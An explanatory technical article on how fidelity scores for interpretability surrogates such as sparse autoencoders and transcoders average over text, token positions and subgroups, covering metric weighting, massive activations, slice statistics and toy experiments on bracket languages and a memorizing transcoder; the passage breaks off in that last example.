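# Measuring surrogate fidelity by task, token position and input subgroup

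## What a fidelity score measures and what it averages over

In interpretability research, a surrogate is a simpler or more readable model that people study in place of the original neural network. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original network's activations or outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. Researchers who release a surrogate for a language model usually publish one or two fidelity scores with it, each an average over a large sample of ordinary text. People then use the surrogate to study much narrower things, such as how the model adds two numbers, why it refuses a request, or how it handles a question in French. The surrogate's fidelity on any of these may differ from the average.

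Researchers use a surrogate because the original model is nearly impossible to interpret directly. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into an activation, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, an attention component moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The network's individual units, called neurons, tend to respond to many unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the dominant remedy, which is to fit a second network whose activations are sparse and individually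 meaningful, and to treat findings about the second network as findings about the first.

That last step only works where the two networks agree. Suppose someone uses a surrogate to trace how a chatbot comes to refuse a scrambled request for malware. If the surrogate matches the chatbot well on news articles but badly on scrambled text, the trace describes only the surrogate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic warn that even a surrogate with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original's, and so go badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. When they traced a scrambled malware request, almost everything their method displayed on the scrambled tokens was reconstruction error.

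### From sparse autoencoder to replacement model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. It takes the activation $x$ at one site in the model and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, most of which the function $\sigma$ sets to zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, weighted by $f$. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on active features. Designs differ mainly in $\sigma$. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes strengths below a threshold learned for each feature. The average number of active features per token is usually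 called L0.

To splice in the SAE, we run the model normally up to the site, replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, and run the later layers on the result. If the output barely changes, the SAE has kept the information the model needed, but its features may still be meaningless. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could in theory reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing. They call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity a necessary but not sufficient test.

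An SAE rebuilds a representation and leaves the computation between representations alone. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted the computation. With ordinary SAE features on both sides of an MLP, a researcher can show that a "Polish last names" feature before the MLP helps to switch on some feature after it for one input, but can't tell from this whether the link holds for other inputs. Their answer was the transcoder, a wide, sparse network that learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

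$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x).$$

Splicing in a transcoder means replacing the MLP with it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses large transcoders, one for every layer, with 163,840 features each.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all the layers together. Each feature takes its input at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder for each. If $a^{k}$ stands for the feature strengths at layer $k$, the CLT rebuilds the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

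$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k},$$

and training minimises the squared error summed over layers, again with a sparsity penalty. The attraction is economy, since one CLT feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found an average path from input to output of 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. They also concede the cost. If the original really does work through the longer chain, the tidier graph misdescribes it.

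A full replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction and attention computed as usual. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its input is a residual stream that contains its own errors from earlier layers, and these can compound. With Anthropic's largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's in only about 50% of test cases.

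A local replacement model, by contrast, is built for a single prompt. Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, then add an error term at every layer and token. Each error term is the exact difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's version. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the result can match the original's activations exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this by supplying whatever the CLT missed. Ameisen and colleagues liken the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and drifts from it elsewhere. To measure fidelity, they had to disturb both models in the same way and compare the responses. One layer after the disturbance, the responses had a cosine similarity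 of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### The scores and their formulas

Most fidelity scores start from cross-entropy loss (CE), the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over tokens. Delta loss is the rise in that number when the surrogate goes in:

$$\text{delta loss} = \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}.$$

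If the loss goes from 2.50 to 2.62, delta loss is 0.12 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Is 0.12 a lot? Loss recovered tries to answer by comparing the damage with that of wiping out the activation altogether. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}},$$

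where "ablated" means that zeros replace the activation. If zeros drive the loss up to 10.50, the SAE above scores 1 − 0.12/8.00 = 98.5%. The catch is the denominator. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) substitutes the batch mean for zeros, on the ground that zeros push the model into states it never normally visits and exaggerate the damage. If mean ablation brings the loss only to 6.50, the same SAE falls to 97%. Its errors have doubled, on this scale, without anything about the SAE having changed. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes out both the loss score and a matching score for KL divergence with a zero baseline, so the same caution applies to each of them.

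Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) ignores the model's output and looks only at the activations. It is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A squared error of 20 against a baseline of 100 leaves 0.20 of the variance unexplained, which some papers report as 0.80 explained. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, report that their CLTs explain 0.7 to 0.8 of the variance, so even a sound CLT misses a fifth or more of it.

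KL divergence compares whole output distributions. With $p$ for the original's probabilities and $q$ for those of the spliced model, it is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

If a vocabulary has two tokens, and the original model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the spliced model assigns 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats.

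Top-1 agreement is coarser:

$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{\text{cases with the same top-ranked token}}{\text{all cases}}.$$

Two models agree on a case when they give the same token the highest probability, so agreement on 46 cases out of 50 is 92%. The models agree in the two-token example. They disagree if one gives the tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, even though KL drops to 0.0008. Papers also count different things as a case. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses one answer position per prompt, over 50 prompts at each stage of the task, while other papers use every token in a corpus.

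Average delta loss would equal KL if the next token followed the original model's own probabilities, but real text doesn't follow them exactly. In the example above, the loss rises by 0.12 when the first token comes next and falls by 0.69 when the second does. So a surrogate can predict text better than the original while matching the original poorly. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE that lowers the model's loss but, at 64 active features, has a KL of 495 in the paper's units, against 109 for a TopK SAE. The paper attributes this to sharper prediction and doesn't consider it a defect. That may be fair when the goal is better prediction, but it is a problem for anyone trying to understand the original model, because the original's mistakes are part of what it does and a surrogate that corrects them is less faithful.

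### What the published averages run over

Gemma Scope 2 is Google's open collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 language models, with CLTs for the two smallest. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports delta loss and FVU on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens. The sequences came from Gemma 3's pretraining distribution, as did the SAEs' training data. The averages exclude padding and each sequence's start and end markers.

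Each kind of text therefore gets the same weight in the score as it has in Google's pretraining mix. That mix is proprietary, so an outside reader can't work out how much of the score comes from code or from Turkish. The weighting by position is equally arbitrary. If the sequences are full, the first 64 positions supply about 6% of the tokens, and tokens beyond position 1,024 aren't counted. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a second version of every surrogate on conversations, for the instruction-tuned Gemma models that people talk to, but they evaluate on pretraining text by default and give no separate fidelity score for chat.

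*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Qwen3-Instruct SAE suite, which a team at Alibaba built for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models only. The team trained and scored the SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and reserved a billion tokens for evaluation, again with a context of 1,024. The public corpus makes the test easier to repeat than Google's, but it still tests SAEs for chat models on web pages.

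Both papers split their results by part of the network and by SAE design, but neither gives a fidelity score by kind of text or by token position. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues compare sites, dictionary widths and levels of sparsity. They report higher delta loss for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on MLP or attention outputs, though FVU is roughly the same at all three. In the Qwen3 paper, He and colleagues find attention outputs the hardest to replace. For the residual stream and MLPs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they find good recovery in the first two layers, a marked drop in layers 2 to 4 and gradual improvement after that. The appendices don't give scores by text type or position either. Gemma Scope 2's cover feature frequencies and efficient computation, and the Qwen3 paper's cover the 4-billion-parameter model, a comparison of SAE releases and the details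 of a steering experiment.

The Qwen3 paper breaks results down by input only in that steering experiment, where He et al. amplified a single SAE feature to make the model refuse requests. With steering, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 95% of unsafe prompts from XSTest, a refusal benchmark, but only 55% of those from WildGuard, another safety dataset. They suggest that the feature may transfer unevenly across settings. Part of the gap existed before steering, when the model refused 69% and 41% respectively. Fidelity scores on the two prompt sets would have helped to show whether the SAE was also worse on one of them.

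### Ways of slicing

A slice is a subset of inputs or tokens that share a stated property. The pooled score is the fidelity score computed over all evaluation inputs or tokens together. A fidelity gap is the difference between the scores of two slices, or between a slice's score and the pooled score.

Slicing by task groups inputs by what the original has to do, such as adding numbers or recalling a capital city, and the score often covers only the token that carries the answer. Token position is the number of tokens from the start of the context. Kind of text covers language, source and format, such as French, Python, patents or chat logs. Slicing by group of people sorts inputs by whom they describe or who wrote them, using traits such as sex, age or dialect, and matters most where the original's outputs affect those people.

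Difficulty means difficulty for the original model, and it needs a stated measure, such as the original's loss on the correct token or the entropy (the spread) of its prediction. It can change a pooled score considerably, because a surrogate can match the original on many tokens that almost any competent model would get right. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests surrogates for a reasoning model on 5 million tokens. The base model, with no adapter to imitate the reasoning model, already gave the same top token as the reasoning model 61% of the time, because many tokens are easy to predict. The sparsest adapter reached 86%.

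Task, kind of text and group usually apply to whole inputs, while position and difficulty can change from one token to the next. The slices also overlap. For example, later tokens have more context behind them and are often easier to predict, so a fidelity gap between early and late positions may be due to difficulty. Separating the two effects requires holding difficulty fixed when comparing positions.

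## How an average hides a failing slice

A pooled delta loss is a weighted average of the delta losses on the slices, where each slice's weight is its share of the evaluation tokens. If slice $s$ contains $n_s$ of the $N$ tokens, and the surrogate raises the average loss there by $\Delta_s$, then

$$\Delta_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,\Delta_s,$$

as long as the slices don't overlap and together cover every token. Suppose that 95% of the tokens have a delta loss of 0.05 nats and the other 5% have one of 0.80. The pooled score is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0875 nats.

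The pooled score of 0.0875 nats looks healthy. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports loss increases of 0.080 to 0.238 nats after splicing SAEs into nine language models, so 0.0875 would have been the third lowest. On the failing 5%, though, the correct next token keeps only about 45% of its original probability (as a geometric average, since $e^{-0.80} \approx 0.45$). If the damage there doubled to 1.60 nats, the pooled score would rise only to 0.1275, still lower than the scores of three of the nine models.

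A pooled score limits how bad a slice can be, but only loosely. If no slice has a negative delta loss, a slice's score can't exceed the pooled score divided by the slice's share of the tokens. For a pooled score of 0.0875, the limit is 1.75 nats on a slice with 5% of the tokens and 8.75 nats on a slice with 1%. In the earlier loss-recovered example, replacing the whole activation with zeros raised the loss by 8.00 nats, so a surrogate could do as badly as zeros on 1% of the tokens and still have a pooled score of 0.0875.

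Pooled scores can also rank two surrogates in the wrong order. Say surrogate A has a delta loss of 0.05 on web text and 0.50 on code, while surrogate B has 0.10 and 0.60. A is better on both. But if A's developers test it on an even mix of web text and code, it scores 0.275, and if B's developers test theirs on 90% web text and 10% code, it scores 0.15, so B looks better. This is Simpson's paradox. Testing both surrogates on the same mix removes it. A scores 0.095 and B scores 0.15 on the 90/10 mix, and they score 0.275 and 0.35 on the even one.

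Even when surrogates are tested on the same mix of text, their ranking may depend on the proportions. A surrogate with 0.04 on web text and 0.70 on code beats A only if web text makes up more than about 95% of the tokens. Published scores come from different mixes. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses text from the pretraining distribution of Gemma 1. Gemma Scope 2 uses Gemma 3's, and the Qwen3 team used educational web pages. A difference in delta loss between these releases may come from the text as much as from the surrogates.

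### How each metric weights the slices

Delta loss at least weights slices by something easy to count. FVU doesn't. Write $E_s$ for the total squared reconstruction error on slice $s$, $V_s$ for the total squared distance of its activations from the pooled mean, and $V$ for the sum of all the $V_s$. Then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_s E_s}{\sum_s V_s} = \sum_s \frac{V_s}{V}\cdot\frac{E_s}{V_s}.$$

The overall FVU is an average of each slice's own FVU, $E_s/V_s$, weighted by the slice's share of the variance. If 2% of the tokens have activations large enough to account for 90% of the variance, those tokens get 90% of the weight.

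The formula only works if every slice uses the pooled mean as its baseline. Researchers who compute FVU on a slice alone often use that slice's own mean, which changes the variance they divide by. Prompts built from one template have similar activations, so their variance around their own mean is small. If the surrogate has the same squared error of 10 per token on two slices, the one with a variance of 100 has an FVU of 0.10, while a narrower one with a variance of 40 around its own mean has an FVU of 0.25.

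Loss recovered weights slices by how much damage ablation does. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* defines it, the score is a ratio of two averages over the whole corpus. If ablating the activation raises the loss on slice $s$ by $A_s$, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\sum_s n_s \Delta_s}{\sum_s n_s A_s} = \sum_s \frac{n_s A_s}{\sum_r n_r A_r}\left(1 - \frac{\Delta_s}{A_s}\right).$$

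The slice described earlier has 5% of the tokens and a delta loss of 0.80. If ablation raises the loss by 2 nats on that slice and 10 nats elsewhere, the surrogate recovers only 60% of the loss on the slice. But the slice's weight in the pooled score falls from 5% to about 1%, and the pooled score is 99.1%. Ablation probably does the least damage where the original model was already predicting badly, because its loss there is already high. If so, loss recovered gives difficult tokens less weight than their share of the tokens.

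The large denominator also inflates the pooled figure. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2% against zero ablation. Yet splicing in the SAE raised GPT-4's loss to the level that a model with 10% of its pretraining compute would reach.

Changing the baseline changes each slice's weight in the average as well as the scale of the score. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses batch-mean ablation as its baseline, so a slice's weight depends partly on the other text in the batch. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* uses a zero baseline in its KL score, so tokens get unequal weights in a metric that would otherwise count them equally.

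Delta loss has a different weakness because increases and decreases in loss cancel when averaged. If a surrogate raises the loss by 0.30 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.25 on the other half, the pooled delta loss is 0.025, and the surrogate looks close to perfect. KL divergence can't be negative on any token, so both halves would add to the pooled KL. Surrogates do sometimes lower the loss. *C²R* (2026), which tests a new training penalty for SAEs, reports loss recovered at or above 1 for most of its SAEs, meaning that the spliced model predicts text at least as well as the original on average. That average is compatible with a harmful change on one kind of text and a beneficial one on another.

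A pooled KL can still hide a failing slice by dilution, as in the 95/5 example. But the upper limit on how bad a slice can be always holds for KL, whereas it fails for delta loss as soon as any slice improves.

### One direction with most of the variance

The weighting in FVU matters most when a few activations are enormous. Many language models have massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. Because of these values, most of the variance in the activations lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance.

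Delisle and Tan split FVU along this direction. Any reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $e$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts. The same is true of $x - \bar{x}$, the activation's distance from the mean. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, dividing the total error by the total variance gives

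$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

This is the mixture formula again, with directions in place of groups of tokens. An SAE has a strong incentive to get PC1 right, because the training loss is the squared error. If it reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term vanishes and

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}.$$

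When 90% of the variance lies along PC1 and the SAE reconstructs that component almost perfectly, a total FVU of 0.03 means that the SAE explains 97% of the variance overall but misses about 30% of the variance outside PC1.

To measure this effect in practice, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active features on a middle layer of each model and scored them on 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error, and the approximation above held to within 0.2%. The table gives their figures for six of the nine models. The delta loss figures come from a separate, smaller sample.

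| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAE's total FVU is about 180 times lower than that of the Gemma-2-9B SAE. But its FVU outside PC1 is about 50% higher, and it degrades its model more when spliced in.

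The evidence suggests that models use the variance outside PC1. In GPT-2, a linear prediction from PC1 alone accounts for about 6% of the variation in the entropy of the model's predictions, while the rest of the activation accounts for 60%. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations with PC1 removed, then added PC1 back to the reconstruction. For Qwen, this cut the FVU outside PC1 from 0.33 to 0.22 and delta loss by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Variance explained, which a release would normally report, only rose from 99.96% to 99.98%. In the other eight models, delta loss fell by only 0.6% to 10.6%. PC1 matters too, since deleting it from Qwen raises the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats, but how well an SAE reconstructs PC1 is a poor measure of how well it reconstructs the rest of the activation.

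Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so the problem also appears when comparing different groups of tokens. When Delisle and Tan excluded tokens whose activations were more than ten times the median size, FVU rose from 0.004 to 0.094 for GPT-2 and from 0.0004 to 0.014 for Qwen, because the few excluded tokens had kept the pooled FVU low.

Because of the same effect, removing the tokens with the largest errors can make a score worse. Qwen Scope is a public set of SAEs whose developers left extreme activations out of the training data. One of these SAEs, at a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, has a total FVU of 0.23 over all tokens, but 0.33 without the 0.8% of tokens that have extreme activations. Those tokens account for nearly all of the squared error but an even larger share of the variance, so including them lowers the ratio.

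Changing only the context length can also make a pooled score misleading. Delisle and Tan scored one public SAE for Pythia-160M on contexts of 128 and 2,049 tokens. Total FVU was five times higher on the long contexts (0.119 against 0.024) because PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33%. Despite the higher total, the SAE did slightly better outside PC1 on the long contexts (0.178 against 0.194), which is a real example of the reversal between surrogates A and B.

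How much this affects a released SAE depends on how its developers prepared the activations. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU for several public collections. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so their published figures need little correction. It was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, even though its evaluation leaves out start-of-sequence tokens. For Qwen Scope, it was 98.8 over all tokens and about 1.03 at the early and middle layers after filtering.

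### When FVU and KL rank surrogates differently

Researchers often treat reconstruction error as an easy-to-compute stand-in for damage to the output. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives some support for this, finding that squared error follows a clean power law with both KL and delta loss. But that result comes from comparing SAEs that differ only in size, with the number of active features held fixed.

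*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with the original MLP after most of its neurons are switched off. At each token, the pruned MLP keeps the few dozen neurons with the largest activations, sets the others to zero, and passes the result through its own output weights. On its own, it has an FVU above 1 in Gemma 3 4B, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore add a linear map after the pruned output and train it for 10,000 steps to reduce FVU and KL together.

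With that correction, the pruned MLPs have lower KL than the transcoders but higher FVU, so the choice between them depends on which metric is used. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added other corrections, such as a direct linear path from the layer's input to its output. These lowered FVU but not KL. The pattern recurred across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

They conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The experiment is weaker support for that than it first appears, because the linear map was trained directly on KL and they describe no such tuning for the transcoders. A transcoder with the same extra training might close the gap. Whatever the cause, FVU and KL rank some surrogates for the same layers in opposite orders on the same text. They also tried the replacement score, which measures how much of a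 traced computation runs through features rather than error terms. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active features per token, they found that Gemma Scope's transcoders beat the pruned MLPs but their own TopK transcoders didn't.

If FVU and KL can rank two surrogates differently on the same text, they can also rank two slices differently for the same surrogate. An SAE might have an FVU of 0.30 on poetry and 0.15 on code, but a KL of 0.05 on poetry and 0.20 on code. This would happen if its errors on poetry lay mostly in directions that later layers hardly use. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't split their results by slice, so how often this happens is unknown. A ranking of slices should therefore use the metric most relevant to the claim it supports. That is KL or agreement at the answer token for a claim about what makes the model give an answer, and FVU, preferably with PC1 separated out, for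 a claim about what information an activation contains.

Metrics may also disagree more often when the things they rank are similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined how consistently the metrics in SAEBench, most of which concern feature quality, rank sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 on four SAEs with large design differences. It was 0.08 on SAEs that differed in one setting, so the metrics ranked those almost independently.

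### The cost of smaller samples

Every slice has fewer tokens than the whole, so its score is noisier. If per-token damage has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $n$ independent tokens has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, scores its SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the same amount as Gemma Scope 2. If the standard deviation is 0.5 nats, the pooled delta loss over these 2.1 million tokens has a standard error of about 0.0003 nats. A single position has only one token per sequence, or 2,048 in all, so its standard error is about 0.011 nats.

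That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.022 nats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a known value at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.031 nats. Real damage probably has a few very large values, which would make the standard deviation larger and the normal approximation worse.

The calculation also assumes independent tokens. One token from each of 2,048 unrelated sequences comes close to this. A slice by kind of text doesn't, because it consists of whole documents, and a surrogate that misreads the start of a Python file will probably misread the rest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the correction for test questions that come in groups, and it carries over to tokens in documents. If $z_t$ is the distance of token $t$'s score from the slice's average, then on a large slice the correction comes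 to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{d}\Big(\sum_{t \in d} z_t\Big)^{2}},$$

where the inner sum adds up the distances within one document $d$ before squaring. If high scores occur together, the distances in a document pile up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On two other tests it was 1.88 and 1.10 times as large.

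Documents contain far more tokens than those passages have questions, so even a weak correlation within a document matters. If a code slice has 100,000 tokens from 100 files of 1,000 tokens each, and the scores of any two tokens in the same file have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the average is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, times what it would be if the tokens were independent. The slice is then equivalent to about 9,100 independent tokens, and the standard error rises from 0.0016 to 0.0052 nats.

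Software can handle this by resampling whole documents with replacement and recomputing the score many times. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way. A statistical model with one random effect per document can also be used. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model assumes one typical level of similarity within every group, while Miller's formula estimates that similarity from the data. Miller's formula is safer if some documents are much more repetitive than others.

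Pairing, which means running two surrogates on the same tokens and averaging the difference at each token, recovers some of the precision lost when comparing them on a slice. In the single-position example, each surrogate's standard error is 0.011. Scoring them on separate tokens would give the difference a standard error of 0.0156. Scoring them on the same tokens reduces it to 0.005 if their scores have a correlation of 0.9.

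Testing many slices brings false alarms. With 20 independent slices that are all equally good, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ "significantly" from the average at the 5% level. With 1,024 positions, about 51 will. Holm's method orders the p-values from smallest to largest. For 20 slices, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. The correction must cover every slice tested, including those the paper doesn't report, just as *evalci* corrects for every comparison between models.

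Correcting for many tests makes small failures harder to detect. With Holm's method over 1,024 positions, the worst position would have to be off by about 0.045 nats to count as significant, twice the uncorrected threshold of 0.022. The measured error at the worst position will also be exaggerated. If all 1,024 positions were equally good, chance alone would make the worst of them look about 0.036 nats worse than average. A sound way to avoid both problems is to look for bad slices in one half of the data and measure them in the other, where only a few tests are needed.

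More tokens won't remove the variation between training runs. Two SAEs with the same design and data but different random starting weights learn partly different features, and either could be worse on a given slice by chance. This variation seems small for pooled fidelity. Delisle and Tan report that FVU outside PC1 had a standard deviation between runs of about 0.2% of its value for GPT-2 and 2.6% for Qwen. Chanin found that the basic reconstruction metrics were among only seven of 34 that could reliably distinguish differences between similar SAEs from training noise. Neither paper measures this variation within individual slices, where it could well be larger.

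A real failure is also easy to miss in a small slice. With 200 independent tokens, the standard error is 0.035 nats, and a true gap of 0.05 nats would reach significance less than a third of the time, even before correction for multiple tests.

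## Controlled experiments with known answers

When a surrogate does worse on one slice than on another, we can't tell why from the scores alone. Its training data may have included too few such inputs, or it may have learned a method that differs from the original's but happens to work on other slices. Researchers can distinguish these causes in small experiments where they know the right answer beforehand, because they chose the training data or set the network's weights by hand.

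### Bracket strings and code

A Dyck language consists of strings of balanced brackets, in which each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. The string `([]){}` belongs to such a language, but `([)]` doesn't, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. In `([]{`, the round and curly brackets are still open, so the next closing bracket must be `}`. To predict closing brackets correctly every time, a model has to keep track of which brackets are open and in what order.

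Dyck languages suit experiments on generalization because the rule is exact and anyone can generate as many test strings as they need. An in-distribution test uses new strings generated in the same way as the training strings. A test of systematic generalization uses kinds of strings deliberately withheld from training. These strings can have bracket patterns that never occur in training (`([])` and `{()}` share the pattern open, open, close, close) or deeper nesting than any training string. A model that has learned the rule should still succeed on these strings.

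In a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, researchers trained Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on Dyck languages and code completion, with both sorts of test. They then simplified the trained models with methods common in interpretability research. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which activations vary most, so that one can keep only the top few. Clustering sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with its group's average. The researchers ran these proxies on the same inputs as the original models and compared the predictions.

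The proxies were consistently more faithful on in-distribution tests than on tests of systematic generalization. In some cases the original model generalized to the new inputs and the proxy failed, while in others the proxy generalized better than the original.

A proxy that is less accurate than the original and one that is more accurate both fail at fidelity, and the two failures can be equally bad. Suppose the original predicts 95% of closing brackets correctly on some split and the proxy predicts 70%. The original is right and the proxy wrong on at least 25% of the brackets, so they agree on at most 75%. Swapping the two accuracies gives the same limit. Models with equal accuracy can also disagree. If two models are each right on 70% of the brackets but never make a mistake on the same one, they agree on only 40%.

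A proxy that generalizes worse than the original makes the original look more limited than it is. A proxy that generalizes better is arguably more dangerous to rely on, because someone studying it would conclude that the original has learned a clean rule and would not expect the original's mistakes.

When an SVD simplification works on the training distribution but fails outside it, one likely reason is that the training data determined which directions to keep. If activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a proxy that keeps only the first loses about 1% of the variance. If deeply nested strings raise the variance along the second direction to 100, the same proxy loses half. Clustering has a similar weakness, since it still assigns an activation unlike any in training to one of the old groups. The proxy could also follow the general rule where the original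 does not, if the discarded direction carried a quirk that the original had learned from its training strings.

The researchers concluded only that their results raise questions about how reliably interpretations based on tools like SVD can predict a model's behaviour in novel situations. They didn't test sparse autoencoders or transcoders, but those also learn which directions to represent from a fixed sample of activations, so they could have the same problem.

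### A transcoder that memorizes a frequent input

The Dyck proxies failed on inputs unlike the training data. A surrogate can also have the wrong mechanism on an input that it has seen many times. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrated this with a function whose mechanism is completely known. The function takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

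$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two units process each number, one receiving the number itself and the other its negative, so an input of −0.4 gives 0 + 0.4. No number affects any other.

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this function on random inputs, in which each number was either zero or drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. The transcoders easily found the right solution, with one feature for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side. He then made 5% of the inputs copies of a single point $p$, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. Now the transcoder learned an extra feature, which he calls a datapoint feature. It adds

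$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers set in training. The feature recognizes $p$ and produces $p$. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer switched on for that point.

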